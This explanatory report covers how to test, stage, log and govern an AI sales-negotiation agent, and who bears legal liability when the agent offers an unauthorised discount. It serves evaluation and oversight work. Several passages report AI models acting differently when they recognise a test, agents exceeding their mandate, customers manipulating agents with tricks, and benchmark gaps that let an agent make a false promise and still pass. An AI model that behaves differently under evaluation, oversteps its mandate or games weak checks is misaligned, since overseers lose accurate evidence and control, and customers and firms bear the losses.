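Testing the agent and the checking program separately takes far fewer runs than testing them together. Suppose the agent proposes nothing unauthorised in 300 negotiations, and the program blocks all of 300 deliberately bad contracts. Each failure rate is then probably below 1%. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, fewer than one negotiation in 10,000 should end in an unauthorised contract. Showing that by testing the whole system would take 30,000 negotiations without a failure. But if the agent's usual mistake is to word a lowest-price promise in an unusual way, and the program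 misses half of those promises, the rate could be 0.5%, or 250 contracts a year for a firm with 50,000 negotiations. The bad contracts in the test therefore have to resemble the agent's real mistakes.

The company should also check that its tests would detect a missing limit. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment that planted faults, such as a loosened restriction, in systems of AI agents. Ordinary test suites caught only 40% to 56% of the detectable faults that affected safety, because the agents still completed their tasks. A suite that tried each forbidden action caught all of them. The hosting company therefore needs tests in which the agent tries to sign a forbidden 36-month contract, as well as tests in which a customer asks for 12 months.

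### When the trials mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the runs are not independent, 3,000 of them may count as far fewer trials. Suppose the company wrote 30 scenarios and ran each 100 times. If the agent either always or never fails in a given scenario, the company has in effect made only 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 10% instead of 0.1%. Most cases lie between these extremes. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at only 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 275 trials, and the upper limit is about 1.1%.

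Opponents who adapt are a more serious problem. A customer who finds a phrase that tricks the agent will use it again and may post it online. A weakness that matters in one ordinary conversation in 10,000 could then affect hundreds in a week, and simulating more polite customers would not reveal this risk. The company should pay skilled people to attack the agent and let them change tactics after each refusal. Their results don't give a meaningful breach rate, but the company can report how many hours they needed and the worst contract they obtained.

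Updates also weaken the evidence from the clean runs, because those runs tested only one combination of model, prompt, tools and mandate. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a continuously updated test of customer-service agents, shows that even the same model can score differently depending on which provider runs it. A company can afford to repeat simulated tests after every update. One task with GPT-5.1 cost OpenRouter about $0.39 on average, so 3,000 negotiations of similar length would cost roughly $1,200. Most of the expense is in writing hundreds of realistic, varied scenarios.

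### Repeated trials and τ-bench

The best-known tests of whether an agent follows a company's policy are in the τ-bench family. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, launched the original in June 2024. The agent gets a policy manual and tools for tasks such as changing bookings and issuing refunds, and another model plays the customer. A program then compares the agent's changes to the database with the correct ones. As in the hosting company's case, customers often ask for things the policy forbids, though the test doesn't involve bargaining over price.

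τ-bench also measures whether an agent succeeds every time it attempts the same task. This measure is called pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%.

Real results don't follow this formula exactly, because tasks differ in difficulty. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 2% on all eight. GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. This is better for a firm than evenly spread failures, because the firm can find the hard tasks and give them to employees.

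More recent models still fail often. On OpenRouter's version of the airline test, GPT-5.1 led with 80.0% in late November 2026. The top 50 entries all scored between 73.9% and 80.0%, and many varied by two or three points between runs, so small differences in rank mean little. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added a harder banking test, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. By December 2026 the best score had risen to 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*.

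Higher success rates don't necessarily mean fewer broken rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability had improved only slightly, though more on τ-bench than on a test of general assistance. The newest models broke τ-bench's rules much less often than the oldest. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

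Progress in following rules is harder to see among recent models. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of the airline tasks and broke no rule in 94.9% of runs. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 93.6% for its successor. These percentages are consistent with 78 runs per model, with violations in four runs for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5, a difference too small to show that either model follows rules better. Even a model with no violations in 78 runs could have a true violation rate of almost 4%, about 40 times the rate the hosting company wants to claim.

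A larger test gives no better support for such a claim. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran models on 657 office tasks across 40 simulated business applications and gave them rules to follow. Every model tested at launch in July broke some of those rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 15 objectives per violation, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 13.5.

AI models also still have difficulty getting the same task right every time. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, which tests work with spreadsheets and documents, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

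### What τ-bench gets wrong

Some failures on the original test came from faulty answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an outside audit had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, some keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy prohibited it from cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, using audits by Amazon and others.

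Other defects make agents look better than they are. When the correct response is to refuse, an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, so one that refused every request would pass all such tasks. The program checks what the agent tells the customer only for particular strings, such as a total price. On a refusal task with no required string, an agent could promise a refund, change nothing and still pass. That is close to what went wrong at Air Canada. The string search can also be too strict. An agent that gives a saving as "$23,552.50" fails if the expected string is "23553".

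The simulated customers also introduce errors. OpenRouter reports that they sometimes end a conversation early or reveal their hidden instructions. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the paper on the banking test, reviewers found errors serious enough to spoil the task in 4 of 194 conversations. A 2% error rate hardly matters when the best model scores 51%, but it is 20 times the breach rate that the hosting company wants to measure. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced simulated users with people on 165 τ-bench tasks to measure how differently the two behaved.

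Using an AI model to judge the conversations would catch false promises but would also introduce errors. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compared an AI judge with a programmed check on 488 airline conversations. They agreed on 75%, which is only slightly better than chance given how often each gave a pass. In 16% of the conversations, the judge gave a fail where the program gave a pass, and in 10% it did the opposite. If only three of 3,000 negotiations contained real breaches, a judge like that could still raise hundreds of false alarms. A company should therefore use a program to compare each contract with the mandate, and use an AI judge only to pick out suspicious statements for an employee to check.

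### What the company should measure

An AI negotiator needs tests that τ-bench doesn't include. The hosting company should keep at least five results:

| Measure | What to count | What a weak test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised commitments | Contracts and binding messages outside the mandate, with blocked attempts listed separately | A deal the agent accepts in chat |
| False statements | Factual claims that the company's records contradict | A promise that changes no database |
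| Leaked price limits | Negotiations in which the other side learns the limit or can work it out | A hint, or a predictable pattern of concessions |
| Value lost | The gap between the agent's deals and the best available ones, including good deals it failed to close | An agent that is safe because it refuses everything |
| Broken agreements | Payments and deliveries that the agent wrongly withholds | Any failure after the contract is signed |

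The company can find direct leaks by giving the agent an unusual price floor, such as $3,617, and searching its messages for that number. It can find indirect leaks by varying the floor across 100 negotiations, keeping the target price the same, and having another model guess each floor from the conversation. If the guesses rise and fall with the real floors, the agent is revealing information about its floor.

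A company can measure lost value most easily in simulation, where it knows both sides' preferences. The opponents should include models from several makers, because Liang and Xu found that the division of the surplus depended heavily on which models negotiated with each other.

The company shouldn't combine the five results into one score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

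The company might also want the agent to refer doubtful deals to an employee, which works only if the agent can tell which of its results are doubtful. On the airline test, GPT-5.5 rated its confidence after each task. When a successful run and a failed run were picked at random, its confidence was higher for the successful one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ratings this accurate can help decide which deals an employee should read first, but they are not reliable enough to justify leaving any deal unread.

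### Widening authority in stages

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a closed pilot. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) recommends that companies buying AI agents consider requiring staged deployment, transaction caps and limits on how fast an agent can act. A plan for the hosting company might look like this:

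| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Negotiate with simulated customers and hired attackers | 3,000 varied runs with no unauthorised commitment, and no successful attack that the limits failed to contain |
| Shadow use | Draft replies in real negotiations that an employee conducts | 1,000 drafts with no unauthorised offer or acceptance |
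| Small limits | Sign contracts below $200 a month, up to 50 a week | 1,000 contracts, all checked, with no breach |
| Full mandate | Sign anything the mandate allows | Continued sampling and monitoring |

Shadow use exposes the agent to real customers at no risk, but it tests single replies better than whole negotiations because the customer answers the employee's message, not the agent's draft. If the agent would have offered $3,700 and the employee offered $3,900, the firm doesn't learn how the customer would have responded to $3,700.

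The small contracts provide the most realistic evidence, but only if somebody checks them. If the agent signs 3,000 contracts and employees check 300 without finding a breach, the results support an upper limit of 1% on the breach rate. If employees catch only 70% of breaches, that limit rises to about 1.4%. The plan's 1,000 checked contracts would support a limit of 0.3% at best, so the company's claim of 0.1% would still rest partly on the simulation. The company should therefore increase the number of contracts before their size, to gather more evidence while limiting the loss from each mistake.

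### Records and the withdrawal of authority

When a customer disputes a contract, the company has to be able to reconstruct how the agent reached it. It can't rely on running the negotiation again, because the result may differ. In one of OpenRouter's test runs, GPT-4o-mini cancelled a booking that the airline's policy protected, and in another it refused the identical request.

Besides the checking program's log, the company should therefore save every message with its time, the data the agent looked up, each action it took and the final contract. It should also record which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use and the name of any employee who approved the deal. Mayer Brown also recommends recording policy exceptions and security events, and keeping logs that let a company verify that the agent stayed within its authority. The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records.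 In England, where a party usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, the company would want to keep them for at least that long, subject to data-protection law.

Some events should suspend the agent's power to sign automatically, without waiting for a manager:

- Someone finds a signed contract outside the mandate.
- The model, prompt, tools or mandate changes.
- A customer succeeds in manipulating the agent, even if the contract stays within its limits.
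- The checking program rejects far more proposals than usual.
- Part of the record is missing.

The company has to decide in advance what "far more than usual" means. If the program normally rejects 2 proposals in every 1,000, chance alone would produce 8 or more rejections in only about one of every 900 batches of 1,000, so 8 is a reasonable trigger. Reaching it might mean that an update has damaged the agent, or that customers have found a new trick.

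After most of these events, the agent can go back one stage while the company investigates. A signed contract outside the mandate is more serious, because the checking program has failed as well as the agent. In that case the company should stop all automatic signing that depends on the same program, including signing by other agents.

### Standards and certificates

As of 2026, no widely recognised certificate shows that an AI agent is fit to negotiate contracts. The best-known certifiable standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers a company's management system. An auditor checks whether the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks, monitors its AI systems and corrects problems. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a certified company could still use an agent that often exceeds its mandate.

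AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents published in 2025 by the insurance start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer. It requires outside testing of the agent itself for problems such as invented facts and unsafe use of tools. A customer would still need to ask whether the tests covered contracts like its own and which version of the agent was tested.

Governments have mostly produced guidance so far. Singapore's framework for AI agents doesn't set a pass mark. In the US, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but its work on identity and authorisation wouldn't show how well an agent negotiates.

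### Models that recognise tests

Every simulated test depends on the agent behaving the same way in real use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test. Needham and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same year, describes an experiment that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, after which the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

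A model that recognises a simulated market might also behave worse than it would with a real supplier, for example by bluffing more freely because nobody gets hurt. The company therefore can't correct its test results by assuming that real behaviour will be worse by some fixed amount.

A company can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by building them from past negotiations, with the names changed, instead of inventing customers with round budgets and simple requests. Once the agent is in use, employees can pose as customers, as mystery shoppers do in stores. The company can also compare how often the checking program blocks the agent in tests and in real use. If it blocks 2 proposals per 1,000 in simulation and 10 per 1,000 with customers, the simulation isn't a good guide, whether or not the model recognised it. In that case, the company should base its claim that the agent is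 fit on the contracts it has checked and on limits that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as the checking program's rejection of any 36-month contract, which applies in both settings.

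## Who bears the loss when an AI-made commitment goes wrong?

Suppose the hosting company rents its sales agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on another company's model. The sales director has told the agent to charge at least $10,000 a month for a large group of servers. In a chat, the agent offers them to a customer for $8,000 a month over 20 months, and the customer accepts. The company will receive $40,000 less than it would have at the director's minimum price.

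The offer counts as the company's own act, and a 20% discount looks too ordinary for the company to undo the deal under the law of mistake. So the company has to supply the servers at $8,000 a month and can only try to recover the $40,000 from someone else.

The company would first have to prove the loss. If the customer would have paid $10,000 a month, the company lost $40,000. But suppose the customer would otherwise have gone to a competitor, the servers would have sat idle, and running them costs $6,000 a month. Then the unauthorised contract earns the company $40,000 in profit it wouldn't otherwise have made. Anyone the company sues is likely to make this argument. The examples below assume that the customer would have paid the full price.

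### The agent's vendor

The vendor's contract probably protects it if the hosting company sues. UK lawyers writing on Mondaq report that suppliers commonly exclude liability for an agent's mistakes and require the customer to have people review its actions. Even if the vendor had tested the agent carelessly, the hosting company would need to show that this caused the discount, which is difficult when the same agent may behave differently next time.

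The duty to review makes little sense if the vendor sold the agent as able to work unattended. The lawyers are unsure how courts would treat such terms, because judges are reluctant to read a contract as reducing a party's main obligation to a "mere declaration of intent". In many business contracts, English law also lets courts disregard unreasonable exclusions in a supplier's standard terms.

If the company won, a cap would probably limit its damages. Caps in IT contracts often equal a year's fees. If the agent costs $2,000 a month, the company could recover at most $24,000 under such a cap, leaving it $16,000 short.

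A customer may try to avoid the cap by alleging gross negligence, because many contracts exempt gross negligence from the cap. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should buy 10 chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, spending $100,000 instead of $1,000. The allegation would be plausible if the vendor had put no limit on repeated orders. It would be much weaker for the server discount, because most buyers of such software expect an error like one wrong price in thousands of negotiations.

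### The model developer

The hosting company has no contract with the model's developer if it rents the agent from a vendor. If it had built the agent itself, the developer's standard terms would apply. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 are similar on most points:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer must do | Judge whether outputs suit its use, including when a person should review them | Judge whether outputs are accurate and suitable; it is "solely responsible" for their use |
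| What the developer promises about quality | Nothing: it supplies outputs "as is" | The service will match its documentation, but outputs may be inaccurate |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, except in cases such as gross negligence |
| Cap on damages | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Outsiders' claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
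| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Those about its data, or about uses that break Anthropic's rules | Those about its application, its inputs and outputs, or uses that break the agreement |

Under either contract, the company would probably recover nothing. Neither developer promises that a model will obey a price limit, so the company would have difficulty showing a breach. Both contracts also exclude lost profits, and Anthropic's excludes lost revenue and contracts too. The company could argue that these clauses cover only indirect losses and that the missing $2,000 a month is a direct loss, but this argument helps only if there was a breach.

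The cap would limit even a successful claim. Conversations in OpenRouter's test cost about $0.39 on average, so 50,000 negotiations a year would cost about $19,500, less than half the loss. For services still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the cap to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less.

A business that uses an AI agent may even have to pay the AI's developer. If the hosting company's agent falsely tells a customer that the company backs up its data, and the customer loses the data and sues OpenAI, the hosting company would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, with no cap. Anthropic's version of this obligation is narrower, but it covers uses that break its usage policy. Since 12 November 2026 that policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions about individuals, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). A discount on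 servers is unlikely to count as such a decision, but a lender that let Claude reject loan applicants without human oversight could have to pay Anthropic's costs if one of them sued Anthropic.

Meta's new terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, make business customers entirely responsible for AI errors, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. A business accepts the terms by continuing to use Meta's products. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes the phrase "solely responsible" from the updated terms of one of the biggest builders of AI agents, apparently Meta.

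OpenAI used this wording in 2025, and its *Business Terms*, which appear to be older, contain nearly the same sentence. Such terms now reach more companies, because Meta's cover any business with a Facebook page or a WhatsApp Business account. The terms bind only those who accept them, so a shopper who never agreed could still sue Meta, for example for negligence.

Developers can reasonably argue for strict terms because the price of a model doesn't include insurance. If one negotiation in 1,000 led to a $40,000 loss, covering these losses would cost $40 per negotiation, about 100 times what the model costs to run. Even if the average loss were only $500, the cover would cost 50 cents and more than double the price. The developer also cannot know how much a wrong discount would cost each customer.

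### Terms that share the risk

A customer with some bargaining power can get better terms from the vendor. The lawyers on Mondaq suggest defining how the agent should behave and tying a warranty or part of the vendor's payment to that standard. They also advise customers to ask for a higher liability cap, approval checkpoints in the software, and cover for harm the agent does to the customer's own customers. A customer should refuse sole responsibility for oversight if the software gives it no practical way to intervene.

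For the hosting company, the difference might look like this:

| | Standard terms | Negotiated terms |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's promise | Reasonable care in building the agent | The agent can't offer or accept a price below the recorded minimum |
| Lost revenue from a discount | Excluded | Covered if the vendor broke its promise |
| Company's own share | Everything the terms exclude | The first $5,000 |
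| Cap | One year's fees, $24,000 | Three years' fees, $72,000 |
| Likely recovery | Nothing | $35,000 |

The vendor can control whether it keeps the negotiated promise, provided its software checks each price before the agent sends a message. The promise doesn't make the vendor responsible for the company's own errors. If the sales director had mistakenly recorded $8,000 as the minimum, the company would bear the whole loss.

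Whether a vendor would accept these terms depends on how often its price check fails. If one customer in 100 suffered such a loss each year, the promise would cost the vendor an average of $350 per customer, about 1.5% of the annual fee. But a fault in the check could affect all 400 customers at once. At $35,000 each, the claims would total $14 million, more than the $9.6 million the vendor collects in annual fees. The vendor would therefore want to limit its total payments to all customers, and each customer should ask how much money or insurance is available to pay claims.

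The hosting company could also borrow a term from OpenAI, which reserves the right to correct pricing errors even after a customer has paid. A similar clause might let the hosting company raise the price back to $10,000. The customer could reply that a negotiated discount isn't a pricing error, so the clause would have to refer to a minimum price that the company can prove it had set. Customers might then be less willing to bargain with an agent whose prices the company can change afterwards.

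### Insurance

Ordinary business insurance probably wouldn't cover the discount. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and damage to property. Professional liability policies cover claims by customers who lost money through the company's mistakes, but this customer got cheap servers and lost nothing. Cyber policies mainly cover attacks, and this loss didn't result from one. Some insurers are also reducing their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

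A few insurers cover poor performance by AI systems directly. The start-up Armilla launched such a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. If such a policy compares an agent's results with an agreed baseline, a single bad discount might not trigger a payment. The insured company would have a better claim if the agent's rate of unauthorised commitments had risen from 0.1% to 2%.

Insurance is also a poor way to pay for small, frequent mistakes. If the company expects to lose $40,000 once every four years, its average loss is $10,000 a year, and an insurer would have to charge more than that to cover its own costs. Insurance makes more sense against a run of losses that could bankrupt the company, but insurers fear those losses most because many policyholders could claim at once.

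Governments could make insurance compulsory. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports that speakers at a Washington event discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on insurance for nuclear accidents. That proposal concerns catastrophes, so it would do little for a company that has sold servers too cheaply.

### Payments, and shoppers whose own agents err

The payment provider has the least to do with the $40,000. It collects $8,000 a month, as the contract requires, so it has no payment error to correct.

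Payment rules matter more when an agent spends money. Suppose a shopper's AI assistant orders the wrong television and pays $900 from her bank account. In the US, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. If a thief uses her debit card and she reports the loss within two business days, she normally bears no more than $50.

That protection probably doesn't cover the television. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without her authority and she gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person she gave access to the account, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer use it. In this case, the consumer gave her assistant access to the account and received the television. The bank could also argue that software isn't a person, which would make the transfer her own act.

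Clemens, in *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, argues that the rule would leave consumers without their usual right to dispute such purchases. He wants the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to make clear that using an agent doesn't waive all rights to have errors corrected. The gap is real but somewhat narrower than he suggests. Regulation E would still apply if the bank transferred $9,000 instead of $900, and the shop may accept a return. The result is harder to predict if a dishonest website used prompt injection to make the assistant pay, because Regulation E protects people whose card details a thief obtained by fraud.

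The assistant's provider is unlikely to refund the shopper either. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all actions that Claude takes for them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might find a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user unconscionable and refuse to enforce it. Providers offer merchants little protection too. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap OpenAI's liability to a merchant at $1,000, one-fortieth of the hosting company's loss.

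### What legislation adds

A California statute, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie points out that it preserves other defences, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the hosting company sued its vendor in California, the vendor couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but it could still argue that the company had set the minimum price incorrectly, and it could rely on the exclusions in its contract. The statute doesn't create a new right to compensation. In US negligence law, a company usually can't recover a purely financial loss from a business it has a contract with, so the hosting company's claim would still depend mostly on the contract.

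The EU's new product liability directive wouldn't help the hosting company or the shopper with the wrong television either, although it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets individuals claim for injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A purely financial loss isn't enough for a claim.

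The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants would be more useful to the shopper if a legislature adopted them. Under them, she might have to pay the shop but have a claim against the supplier of a defective assistant. For now, she would have to rely on existing EU law, which lets consumers demand a repair, a price reduction or a refund for defective software but leaves most questions about compensation to each country.

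US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the June draft would require an agent's provider to act as a prudent person would and impose duties that no contract can waive. If Congress enacted these duties, a provider couldn't avoid them with a contract term that makes users "solely responsible". Warner presented the draft mainly as consumer protection, so it might not help a company whose agent sells servers.

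### Logs and disputes

The customer can prove its case with a copy of the chat, which shows the $8,000 offer and the acceptance. To recover from its vendor, the hosting company has to show that the minimum was $10,000 when the agent made the offer and that the vendor's software failed to apply it. The vendor, its opponent in this claim, may hold the records of both. The vendor contract should therefore give the hosting company a right to copy the complete logs at any time.

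A company that builds its own agent can also lose evidence if it ends its agreement with the model's developer before exporting its records. OpenAI, for example, deletes a customer's inputs and outputs within 30 days after the agreement ends, unless the law requires it to keep them or the customer has agreed otherwise. The customer should export them before cancelling.

Even complete logs may not explain why the agent offered the discount. They can show that the agent read the minimum price and then offered less, but any reasoning it recorded may not accurately reflect what caused the output. It is easier for the company to prove that a simple promise was broken, such as a promise that no price will fall below the minimum, than to prove careless design, because it doesn't need to explain the model's behaviour.

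The cost of a dispute may also exceed what the company can recover. Anthropic and OpenAI both require customers to try informal talks, for 45 and 60 days respectively, and then to go to arbitration. If liability is capped at $19,500 and a lawyer charges $500 an hour, 39 hours of work would cost as much as the company could win.

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman argue that commerce between AI agents needs new legal infrastructure. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they are concerned that it may be hard to prove what an agent agreed to, that one error may recur across thousands or millions of transactions, and that some payments, such as those in stablecoins (digital currencies tied to an ordinary one), can't be reversed.

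McCormack's organisation would benefit from more arbitration, but the problem of repeated errors is still serious. If the $40,000 consisted of $20 overcharges to 2,000 consumers, few of them would hire a lawyer, and many companies' terms prevent consumers from bringing a class action. A cheap procedure that decided all 2,000 claims from the same logs would help. So would a payment system that held the money until the deadline for objections had passed.

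The opposing view is that existing law is mostly enough. Clemens quotes Jodie Kelley, who heads a trade association for payment companies, as telling Congress in January 2026 that existing principles of authorisation, consent and liability apply to AI agents. Clemens expects courts to work out the details, although he also wants regulators to update particular rules. The hosting example supports much of this view, because a court can use existing contract law to decide that the discount binds the company. Existing law helps less with proof and small claims. Companies can fix part of that themselves by agreeing to keep shared, signed records, like the receipts already used in the AP2 payment protocol. New contract law seems less urgent than cheap ways to use such records in a dispute.

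### Who could have prevented the discount most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. This gives that party a reason to take the precaution, which lowers the total cost. The same principle underlies the case for strict attribution, which makes a hosting company honour a discount its AI system offered.

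Whether the hosting company, the vendor or the developer should bear the loss depends on what caused it. Suppose a program that checks every price costs $60,000 to build. The vendor can build it once for 400 customers, at $150 each, whereas separate versions at $5,000 each would cost them $2 million in total. The vendor should therefore normally pay when the check is missing or faulty. The hosting company should pay if its sales director recorded the wrong minimum price, because only it can cheaply prevent that mistake. The developer could reduce errors by training a better model, but it can't cheaply guarantee that the model will obey every customer's limits.

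The principle is less helpful when several parties could each have prevented the loss. The vendor could have built a better check, and the company could have sampled the agent's contracts and found the fault before it reached this customer. If the vendor had to pay for the whole loss, the company would have less reason to sample contracts and might give the agent more authority than it would if its own money were at risk. The negotiated terms partly address this by making the company bear $5,000 of the loss.

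The party that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost may also be unable to pay for it. A vendor that owes $14 million after one fault may go bankrupt, leaving its customers to bear most of the loss. Requiring the vendor to carry insurance would help, but it would raise the agent's price for everyone, including customers whose contracts are too small to need the coverage.

Companies can often correct a poor legal rule by negotiating a better division of the risk, but a small firm can't negotiate a developer's standard terms or reject Meta's without leaving its platforms. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model at 39 cents a conversation can defend terms that leave the $40,000 loss with the customer, because the customer or its vendor can check prices much more cheaply. Such terms are harder to defend for a vendor that sold a complete sales agent and advertised a price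 limit that didn't work.
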